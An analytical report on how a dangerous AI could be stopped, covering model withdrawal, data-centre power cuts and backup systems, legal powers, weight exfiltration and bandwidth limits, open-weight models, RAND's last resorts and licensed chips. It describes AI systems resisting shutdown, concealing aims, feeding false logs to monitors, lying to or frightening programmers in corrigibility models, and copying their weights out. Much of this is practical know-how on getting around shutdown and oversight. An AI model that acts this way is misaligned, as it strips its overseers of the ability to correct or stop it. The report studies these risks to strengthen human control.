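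Tasks already under way can also continue after a model is withdrawn. When Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5, it moved customers' custom agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model (Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026)). This is sensible for an agent that files meeting notes, but if an agent is carrying out a harmful plan on its user's instructions, the replacement model may continue the plan. The switch could still slow the attack, because the replacement may be less capable or more likely to refuse. To end the task, somebody has to stop the agent's software, which usually runs on a computer owned by the customer or by a company like Notion.

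Programs that an agent has already started or scheduled also keep running without any model. A sudden stop can leave a job in a worse state than if the agent had finished it or never started. For example, if an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new system and deletes each old entry before writing the new one, stopping it between the two steps loses an appointment. Developers can reduce this risk by making agents write new data before deleting the old.

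A developer can more easily find what an agent left behind if it has kept records. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it retain their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days so it can detect misuse. After a withdrawal, Anthropic could search those records for programs an agent had started or messages the agent had sent. But if the agent had scheduled something two months ahead, Anthropic might already have deleted the evidence by the time anyone looked for it.

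## Cutting the electricity to data centres

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model and was willing to obey the order. If a developer lacks that control or refuses to use it, officials might try to stop the AI by cutting its electricity. But companies build data centres to keep computing through a power cut, so an AI inside one would usually keep running after the utility disconnected the building.

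### What happens when the grid supply fails

Suppose a utility cuts the power to a data centre at noon. Small stores of energy inside the newest servers respond within milliseconds, and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, takes over in under a second, according to occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts*. The batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts, according to *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and diesel generators usually take over within about a minute. By 12:01 the building is running on diesel, and the computers have kept working throughout "without dropping a transaction", as Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's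 *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

Data centre operators commonly store enough fuel to run their backup generators at full load for one to three days, and arrange for deliveries after that. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, and that the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days.

The fuel figures are for a site with every machine running, so an AI that needs fewer machines could last longer. If a site has fuel for 48 hours at full load and the AI needs only a tenth of the machines, an operator who switched off the rest could probably keep the AI running for well over a week.

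Some data centres also have their own power stations. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* describes a lawsuit over the gas turbines that supply xAI's Colossus 2 near Memphis. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that brought the suit, counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Officials would have to cut off both the gas and the grid supply to stop the power at a site like this.

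### Switching off inside the building

An emergency power-off disconnects the machines from the grid and the backup supply at the same time. It is usually a covered button near the exit of a computer room. Staff or firefighters can press it before dealing with a fire or an electrocution. This opens the circuit breakers, and the machines stop in under a second.

RAND's Michael Vermeer is right that stopping an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy" (Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*), if the person doing it is in the building and knows which machines to unplug. A utility engineer at a substation several miles away can't unplug particular machines.

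An emergency power-off button may cover only one of a dozen rooms, and some operators don't install them because a mistaken press would cut power to every customer in the room. Without a suitable button, staff have to stop the generators and open breakers by hand. NERC also describes data centres with small UPS units in the individual server racks. Opening the main breakers there would leave each rack running on its own battery for some minutes, unless the emergency circuit also disconnects those batteries.

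Suddenly cutting the power to a room of servers destroys unsaved work and stops every system running there, possibly including a hospital's records system. Staff who know which racks the AI is using can switch off only those.

### The Northern Virginia event of July 2024

Many data centres left the grid at once in an accident on 10 July 2024. At about 7 pm, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment then tried three times from each end to put the line back into service. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

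About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NERC found that all of it came from data centres. Their own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility had disconnected none of them. Many of these controls counted disturbances and, after three within a minute, typically switched the site to backup until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

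NERC does not report that any of the computers stopped, though the event looked like a mass shutdown to the grid's operators. Anyone who cut the grid supply to stop an AI would be relying on the backup systems to fail, and during this event those systems worked on a very large scale without warning.

The disappearance still endangered the grid. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus makes the generators spin faster, which raises the frequency of the current. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, protective equipment can disconnect power stations or other customers, and the disruption may spread.

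In July 2024 the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to lower it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, customers complained of flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators. MishTalk quotes Mike Bryson, a senior executive at the grid operator PJM, as worrying about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand disappeared in the same way.

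On 22 July 2026, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched from the grid to backup power. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, says that a line fault in Northern Virginia set off the transfer. The first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused a second group using about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect too. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that NERC had warned in March that the largest data centres could cause cascading outages if nobody regulated them.

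Given these events, the risk to the grid is a weak argument against disconnecting one data centre in an emergency. Even a 1,000-megawatt site uses only about a quarter of what the grid lost in July 2026, and operators who knew that a cut was coming could lower generation beforehand. The risk is more serious if officials don't know which site is running the AI and want to disconnect all the data centres in a region. If they cut off 12,000 megawatts in blocks of 1,000 and allowed ten minutes for the grid to settle after each, the last block would lose its supply 110 minutes after the first, and each site would switch to diesel when it was cut off.

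### The Brown University white paper

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop an AI that had escaped control.

The paper ranks six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest:

1. The developer or the company using the AI detects the problem.
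2. They voluntarily cut its network access and revoke its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect it.
6. Officials have the grid supply cut off.

Cutting the grid supply is the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly measure. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the other measures could fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have taken over the developer's credentials and monitoring, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could try to cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people responsible, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

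The paper bases its case on a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware, rather than on a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard the law. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a *colocation* data centre, which rents space to many companies. The model's developer has no control over the modified agent or its machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates so many new credentials that nobody has a full list. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

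Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the AI could be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026), grid operators have no assured way to digitally monitor and control even very large sites.

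Cutting the electricity could also fail because backup power can keep data centres running. The paper cites two recent events in which this happened after they lost their grid connection. Its summary does not name the events, but the description fits the Northern Virginia transfers to backup power in July 2024 and July 2026, and one of about 1,500 megawatts that PJM lists for February 2025.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) treats the law as the main obstacle to cutting the power. Grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Ordering network companies to disconnect the AI instead would mean reaching many private firms, and missing one could leave it connected. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for such an order ill-suited, untested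 or both.

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if the companies refuse to act, and they call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". They also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers before people detect it and issue an order.

### What changes if the operator cooperates

Most of these obstacles disappear if the data centre's operator wants to help. The operator knows which racks each customer rents and can open the breakers between the backup supply and those racks, so it doesn't need the utility and other customers can keep their power. It needs no court order to switch off its own equipment, and colocation contracts often allow it to suspend a customer who endangers others.

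In the paper's own example, the developer cannot stop the agent and the firm doesn't know that anything is wrong, but the colocation company could still switch off the firm's racks. Cutting power from the grid would matter only if that company refused, couldn't be reached or had lost control of its building. The paper's warning therefore applies mainly to uncooperative or compromised operators, although its opening claim about official powers is broader.

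Even if the operator of a data centre is willing to help, somebody still has to trace the attack to the right building and convince the operator that the request is real. A careful manager might hesitate to cut off a paying customer whose logs look normal, especially if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. If the AI has broken into the software that runs the building, the screens may show that the racks are off when they are still on, so staff need to check the breakers themselves. Switching off one building also doesn't stop copies of the AI running elsewhere.

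If the operator refuses, cutting the electricity depends on having the legal authority to do so. Fire crews already have the utilities to burning buildings cut off without going to court first, but a fire is a visible danger at the site. An AI's victims may be in another state, and the operator may deny that the attack is coming from its machines. Police can enter a building without a warrant to protect someone in immediate danger, but it is unclear whether this would allow them to switch off a data centre because of an attack elsewhere.

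Colgan and colleagues' preference for the courts makes sense because a judge could order the operator to switch off the machines themselves, which a grid cut doesn't achieve. But a court might not act quickly enough. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, but a company with good lawyers can greatly prolong the process. The NAACP sued xAI over its turbines on 14 April 2026, and more than six months later the court had not ruled on its request for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. That dispute is about air pollution permits, and a judge would presumably move faster during an attack on hospitals.

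If a state asked a court to cut off a data centre's electricity, the federal government might even take the company's side. In the xAI case, the Justice Department intervened for the company, and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

The white paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it. The criticism is only partly fair. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to build shutdown controls, though these might be useless if a customer ran a modified copy on rented machines, as in the paper's example. The British amendment addressed the problem more directly, since it would have required data centres to have shutdown equipment on site and hold regular drills.

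### Rules that already take large users off the grid

Texas has the clearest law on disconnecting data centres. Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical users to accept power cuts during *firm load shed*, according to Utility Dive. In this last resort during a power shortage, the grid operator orders utilities to black out some customers so that the whole system doesn't fail. The rule covers users connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. These users must install equipment that allows their power to be cut, according to an official analysis by the Texas Legislature.

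Another part of the law applies before blackouts begin. After using almost every other tool, the grid operator can have utilities require large users either to start their backup generators or to reduce their demand (COMPASS, 2025). Both options help the grid equally, but only reducing demand would help stop an AI, because a data centre that starts its generators can keep every machine running.

Texas legislators wrote these rules for electricity shortages, so they don't cover a dangerous AI. The equipment could still be useful because it lets utilities disconnect a large site quickly. Before utilities could use it to shut down an AI, the legislature would have to add AI emergencies to the permitted reasons for disconnecting a site and require a switch that also cuts off the backup supply.

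Federal emergency powers have the same limitation. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes how section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines in wars and emergencies. In 2026 the department also used such orders to let PJM and Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, make data centres switch to their own generators during heat waves. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that neither had done so by late July. PJM had, however, warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. A grid operator may thus be able to get a data centre off the grid within 15 minutes, but only by having it switch to diesel generators, which would keep its computers running.

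Even rules for power shortages meet some resistance. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more responsibility when power is scarce.

After the transfers in Virginia, PJM and other authorities also want new rules that keep data centres connected to the grid during brief faults. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told NERC to submit a first set of standards by 31 December 2026, and PJM expects the requirements for staying connected during faults to follow in 2027.

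These standards could also help in an AI emergency because NERC would have to register the sites they cover. Savalia reports that grid planners are already asking for details of UPS settings and protective devices. Officials with access to such records could find out in advance how a site's backup power works. But NERC's draft threshold for registration is 20 megawatts. A full rack of the latest AI chips draws very roughly 130 kilowatts, so a site with a hundred such racks could go unregistered.

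### How long a power cut would take

The times below start when officials have decided to act and know which building the AI is in. Most are estimates, because nobody has published a timed test of cutting the power to an AI against its operator's wishes. The fuel figures are typical design values, and the only measured case of a long run on backup power comes from the fire in Loudoun County.

| Stage | Operator cooperates | Operator refuses; officials enter and switch off the machines | Operator refuses; utility cuts only the grid supply |
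|---|---|---|---|
| Get agreement or a court order | 10 to 60 minutes (estimate) | 6 to 72 hours (estimate) | 6 to 72 hours (estimate) |
| Reach the right machines or switches | 30 minutes to 2 hours (estimate) | 2 to 12 hours (estimate) | 1 to 6 hours (estimate) |
| Stop the machines | 5 to 15 minutes (estimate) | 5 to 60 minutes (estimate) | 1 to 3 days of fuel (design value); the Loudoun sites ran for several days (measured) |
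| Total | 45 minutes to 3¼ hours | 8 hours to 3½ days | 31 hours to 6 days, or longer with fuel deliveries |

Suppose people need two hours to notice an attack, trace it and decide to cut the power. If the operator cooperated, the AI would stop at most five and a quarter hours after the attack began. This is well within the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the British test network, though the fastest attacks might succeed. If the operator refused and officials had to enter the building, stopping the AI would take at least ten hours and might take several days. Cutting only the grid supply would take at least 33 hours, too late to stop a typical attack by that model.

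The agent in the white paper's example is much slower. It spends several weeks breaking into its victims' networks, so cutting the power could prevent most of the harm even if it took six days, provided somebody discovered the agent in the first week. The false logs make such an early discovery unlikely.

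## When copies run elsewhere or the system acts to keep running

Cutting the power to a building, or withdrawing a model from the public, stops only the copies that responders know about. An AI that hid its plans until a copy was running elsewhere would be much harder to stop in time.

### The argument from concealment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that a shutdown would probably come too late against such an AI. They do so in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has roughly these premises:

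1. Developers may build an AI that is more capable than people and has aims they did not intend.
2. An AI can usually achieve more of its aims if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown.
3. It can foresee that people would stop it if they learned of its aims. It therefore has a reason to behave well and conceal its plans until they can no longer stop it.
4. Computer security is weak enough for the AI to get a copy out eventually, perhaps to a data centre in a rogue state or, in a smaller version, to stolen computers.
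5. The developer may not notice when its AI becomes capable of this, and may explain away any signs it does notice.

If all five are true, people may not take any warning sign seriously until a copy is already running elsewhere. Noticing the problem would then alone take longer than harm time, so deciding faster or shutting the system down faster would make no difference. The AI would also be choosing when to act, so stop time and harm time would not be independent.

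The last premise has the most evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies have repeatedly seen AIs plan to steal their own weights, and have dismissed each case because the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. OpenAI's staff did something similar in June 2026, when they correctly traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. But Anthropic cut off public access to its newest models in under five hours, although it was under a government order and could offer customers other models.

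There is less evidence for concealment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to deceive human reviewers. But successful concealment would leave no evidence, so a lack of evidence can't settle the matter. People have to look at how developers train these systems to judge whether hidden aims are likely.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that present systems are not capable enough to copy themselves elsewhere. An AI would have to understand its situation, hide its aims even in its own written reasoning, defeat the developer's security, obtain chips, and get a copy working on them. If it had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these five tasks, it would have about a 33% chance of completing them all. Most attempts would therefore probably fail today, but that may change, because models improved quickly at breaking into the British AI Security Institute's test networks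 during 2026.

Others expect weaker systems to try first and fail, which would give people time to respond. If weaker systems make 30 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 30 go unnoticed is only about 4%. But the attempts may not be independent. A developer that leaves a certain kind of test unmonitored, as OpenAI did before the July attack, could miss every attempt made there. An AI that is good at judging its own chances might also wait to try until it was likely to succeed.

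A failed attempt helps only if the developer responds well. If the developer simply trains the AI until the bad behaviour disappears from tests, it may have taught the AI to behave well when someone is likely to be watching. It would be safer to find out why the AI made the attempt, and to keep it off the internet in the meantime.

A third group points out that the most capable models need scarce, expensive chips, whose owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an escaping AI to get around this by making smaller, more efficient copies. A smaller copy would probably be less capable, though, so it might escape and still be unable to cause the catastrophe.

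Developers can also train an AI to accept shutdown, but existing training does not reliably work. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers have also asked whether anyone could design an AI with no reason to resist.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new system it builds is also corrigible. Such an AI would shorten stop time because it would tell people about a faulty alarm or a copy running elsewhere.

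The paper studies a simplified agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The programmers want it to shut down if they press the button and to do its normal work otherwise.

The difficulty is deciding how much utility the agent should get from shutting down. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lie to reassure them, which cuts the chance to 10%, or frighten them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes effort that reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

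| Utility of shutting down | Expected utility if it does neither | If it lies | If it frightens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent values shutting down too little, it does best by lying to avoid it. If it values shutting down too much, it does best by frightening the programmers into pressing the shutdown button, perhaps by doing something harmful. It has no reason to do either if it values shutting down and working equally.

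Soares and colleagues examine a general way of keeping the two equal, called *utility indifference*, which they adapt from work by Stuart Armstrong, another of the authors. It adds a correction to the utility of shutting down:

correction = expected utility of working if nobody presses the button − expected utility of shutting down if somebody does

The agent then gains nothing by making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, but it also has no reason to make sure that a shutdown would work. For example, if the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, because the correction compensates it for any loss after a press.

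The correction also gives the agent an incentive to press the button. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility if the button isn't pressed would rise to 10. The correction would also give the agent 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck to get people to press it.

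The paper also rejects the simpler idea of penalising deception, because an agent that still had a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that the programmers' definition of deception did not cover. It found no design that met all its requirements. The paper stresses that the button is a toy model. Present AI models also learn their behaviour in training rather than following a written utility function. The results therefore show that rewarding an AI for shutting down is harder than it sounds, but do not prove that a real model will resist shutdown.

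Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. A developer might then get useful work from it by promising to shut it down afterwards. If the AI became able to escape its developer's control, it would switch itself off, which would act as a tripwire. This is attractive when time is short, because the shutdown would not depend on anyone noticing the danger. However, the AI might threaten or manipulate people to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem, but the proposal still depends on training an AI to have only this final goal.

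### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) agree that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They examine whether uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason, starting with a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is.

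The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. Switching off has a value of zero, so if the robot waits, the person lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U]. Waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, because the person prevents the harmful actions. The central inequality is

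E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore has an incentive of 4 to leave the switch alone. If it were certain the action was good, waiting and acting would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

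The result depends on the person making the right decision. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 6 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 3, which is still better than acting at once. At 50% it is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her. Waiting stops being the better choice when her error rate reaches 40%, the same as the robot's own chance of being wrong. For a robot that is 95% sure of itself, the limit is 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

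*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot with too much uncertainty is safe but asks so often that it is hardly useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

The game has a more basic limitation as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because it assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. Their argument begins with an AI that has some other goal, and such an AI would have no reason to treat the person's decision as useful information. Soares and colleagues raised a related objection in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants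 work better but have no doubt about the mistaken instruction itself, so it might still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The game also leaves out losses from delay. The robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 from consulting a person who never makes mistakes, so if waiting reduces its payoff by more than that, it does better by acting at once. An AI handling something urgent therefore has less reason to wait, especially if its supervisors are slow to answer.

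### How copying moves the point of no return

As long as an AI runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it at any time before its last act necessary for the catastrophe. Once a complete copy is running somewhere else, locking away the developer's copies no longer stops it. If the AI plans to escape, the developer must stop it before the last necessary part of the weights leaves its machines. The deadline is slightly later if nobody outside could start the copy without the AI's help.

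The time needed to send a copy of a model is the size of its file divided by the bandwidth, the rate at which the connection carries data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight needs one byte. A byte is eight bits, so sending all 8 trillion bits at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second takes 800 seconds.

| Outgoing bandwidth | 1 terabyte | The same model compressed to half the size |
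|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |

Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives operators more time to respond. Under OpenAI's rules, the earliest pause would come about an hour after its monitors detected a problem. By then, the AI could have sent the whole file four times at 10 gigabits a second, but less than half of it at 1 gigabit a second, and that fragment would probably be unusable.

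The limit would have to be very strict to make up for slow detection. In July, 11 days and 17.5 hours passed between the agents' first internet access and the start of OpenAI's shutdown. A one-terabyte copy would take longer than that only if the limit were below 7.9 megabits a second, slower than many home connections. A developer could also limit the total amount of data that leaves in a week, which would catch a slow leak as well as a fast one.

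Such limits on network traffic need not stop a model from serving customers, because text takes very little bandwidth. A token is about four characters, so even a million tokens a second need only about 32 megabits a second before overheads. Images and video need far more. Developers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example to a cloud partner's data centre, and an AI might use the same route. Developers could keep these transfers on a separate connection that opens only after two people approve. The limits would still not stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a disk.

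The copy also needs somewhere to run. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them can barely hold a one-terabyte model, with little memory left to run it. The chips need fast links to each other, several kilowatts of electricity and software to run the model. Thousands of home computers might together have enough memory, but home internet connections are so slow that the model would take a long time to produce each word.

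A shortage of chips may do little to prevent a single copy from running. One copy on eight chips, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $17,500 a month, which an AI might obtain by fraud or from a willing accomplice. A shortage matters much more for large numbers of copies. If every copy sent out another every 13 minutes, there would be 1,024 after a little over two hours, and they would need more than 8,000 chips. An escaped AI would probably run short of chips long before it ran short of bandwidth, and the companies that rent out chips could still cut off its access.

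To stop an escaped AI, responders must find every running copy and every stored file that could start another. They may still prevent the catastrophe if they miss some, as long as the remaining copies can't finish the plan. But they can't know the danger is over, because anyone with a file they missed can start the model again.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model lets people download the file, so copies can run outside its control without the model having to escape. The developer can delete the file from its website and ask hosting sites to do the same. But people who have already downloaded it can keep it on a computer with no internet connection, rename it or pass it on. The developer doesn't know where all the copies are and can't send them a command.

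A legal ban could still reduce the model's use. Large cloud companies would probably stop offering it, and a business might delete it rather than risk a fine. A ban would help if the danger comes from widespread careless use, but much less if it comes from one determined group that already has the model and the chips to run it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on having trained it to accept shutdown or refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can train it further and may be able to remove that behaviour. A timer in the accompanying software would not help either, because users can run the weights with different software. The developer's last reliable chance to stop the model is therefore before release, so any test that might reveal a dangerous ability has to take place by then.

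### RAND's three last resorts

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, governments would need a way to reach copies they couldn't locate. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government and can keep running without human maintenance. It leaves out measures against particular sites, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

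A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and damage small components connected to it. But one explosion produces a pulse close to this strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Portugal. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

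A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the electromagnetic pulse tenfold, and many data centres may have similar protection. The attack could therefore spare the computers running the AI while wrecking the power grid and communications that people need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

Each pulse acts almost instantly, but the atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long. If recovery took ten minutes and the explosions had to happen one at a time, 150 of them would take about 25 hours. Vermeer thinks a government that knew where the AI was would do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

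**A global internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach through the border gateway protocol (BGP). If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of the companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
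- The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are American. Shutting these servers down would take effect slowly, because other computers keep copies of the records. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need them.
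- Workers could disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some data.

Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. Responders would also lose the network they need to coordinate. None of these would switch off the AI, which could keep running on every machine it had already reached.

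**AI tools.** Vermeer also considers specialised AI that would spread from computer to computer to pursue the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunters might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But to win, the hunters might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too. A built-in kill switch would reduce this danger, though the rogue AI might find and use it.

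Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative. They might act fast once released, but somebody would have to build and test them before the emergency. In August 2003, a much simpler program of this kind, the Welchia worm, removed another worm, Blaster, from the computers it infected and tried to install Microsoft's security update. Its search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted some networks.

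Vermeer suggests that governments combining the options might begin with AI tools, use an internet shutdown to limit the AI's spread, and use the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else had failed. He concludes that even this might not be enough, and that governments should focus on preventing such an AI from arising and agree on joint plans in advance. That seems right on his assumptions, but if an AI had only a few copies in known places, the narrower measures in earlier sections would be faster and far less destructive.

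### How fast Egypt cut its internet

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their BGP announcements on the government's orders. Within about 20 minutes, roughly nine-tenths of the country's networks were unreachable from abroad. That time does not include the government's preparations.

The cut was incomplete. Noor, a smaller provider whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected until 31 January. Some Egyptians used ordinary telephone lines to dial internet providers abroad, and cables that cross Egypt continued to carry traffic between Europe and Asia. The providers restored service on 2 February. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million.

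An AI sending data at 10 gigabits a second could have moved a one-terabyte file of its weights out of the country before the last of the main providers disconnected. A copy inside Egypt could have kept running after the shutdown. Dial-up connections would have been far too slow to send the weights, but fast enough for short messages between copies. Egypt had only a few large providers, all under one government, while a global shutdown would need many governments to give the same order at almost the same time.

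### Chips that need a licence

A licensed chip would stop unless somebody regularly gave it permission to continue. In one version, suggested by Mark Nitzberg, that permission would be a message sent every minute. The chip would contain a secure circuit with its own identity. The holder of a secret cryptographic key would sign a licence for that chip, valid for a certain time or amount of computing. The circuit would check the signature and shut down or slow the chip when the licence ran out.

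Letting a chip's licence expire would work on copies that the developer doesn't control, including stolen models and open-weight ones, as long as they ran on licensed chips. Officials would not have to reach the machine or get the owner to cooperate. But they would have to know which chips were running the AI, or else let every licence expire except those of users, such as hospitals, whose machines inspectors had checked.

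The length of the licence determines how long a stop takes. With a one-minute licence, every chip would stop within a minute of the decision, but a two-minute fault in the licensing service would also shut down every chip. With a 30-day licence, the service could fail for several days without affecting most users, but a chip could take up to 30 days to stop, or 15 on average if renewals were evenly spread. A one-day licence might be a reasonable compromise against an AI that needed weeks to do damage, but it would be too slow against one that could copy itself to unlicensed chips in minutes.

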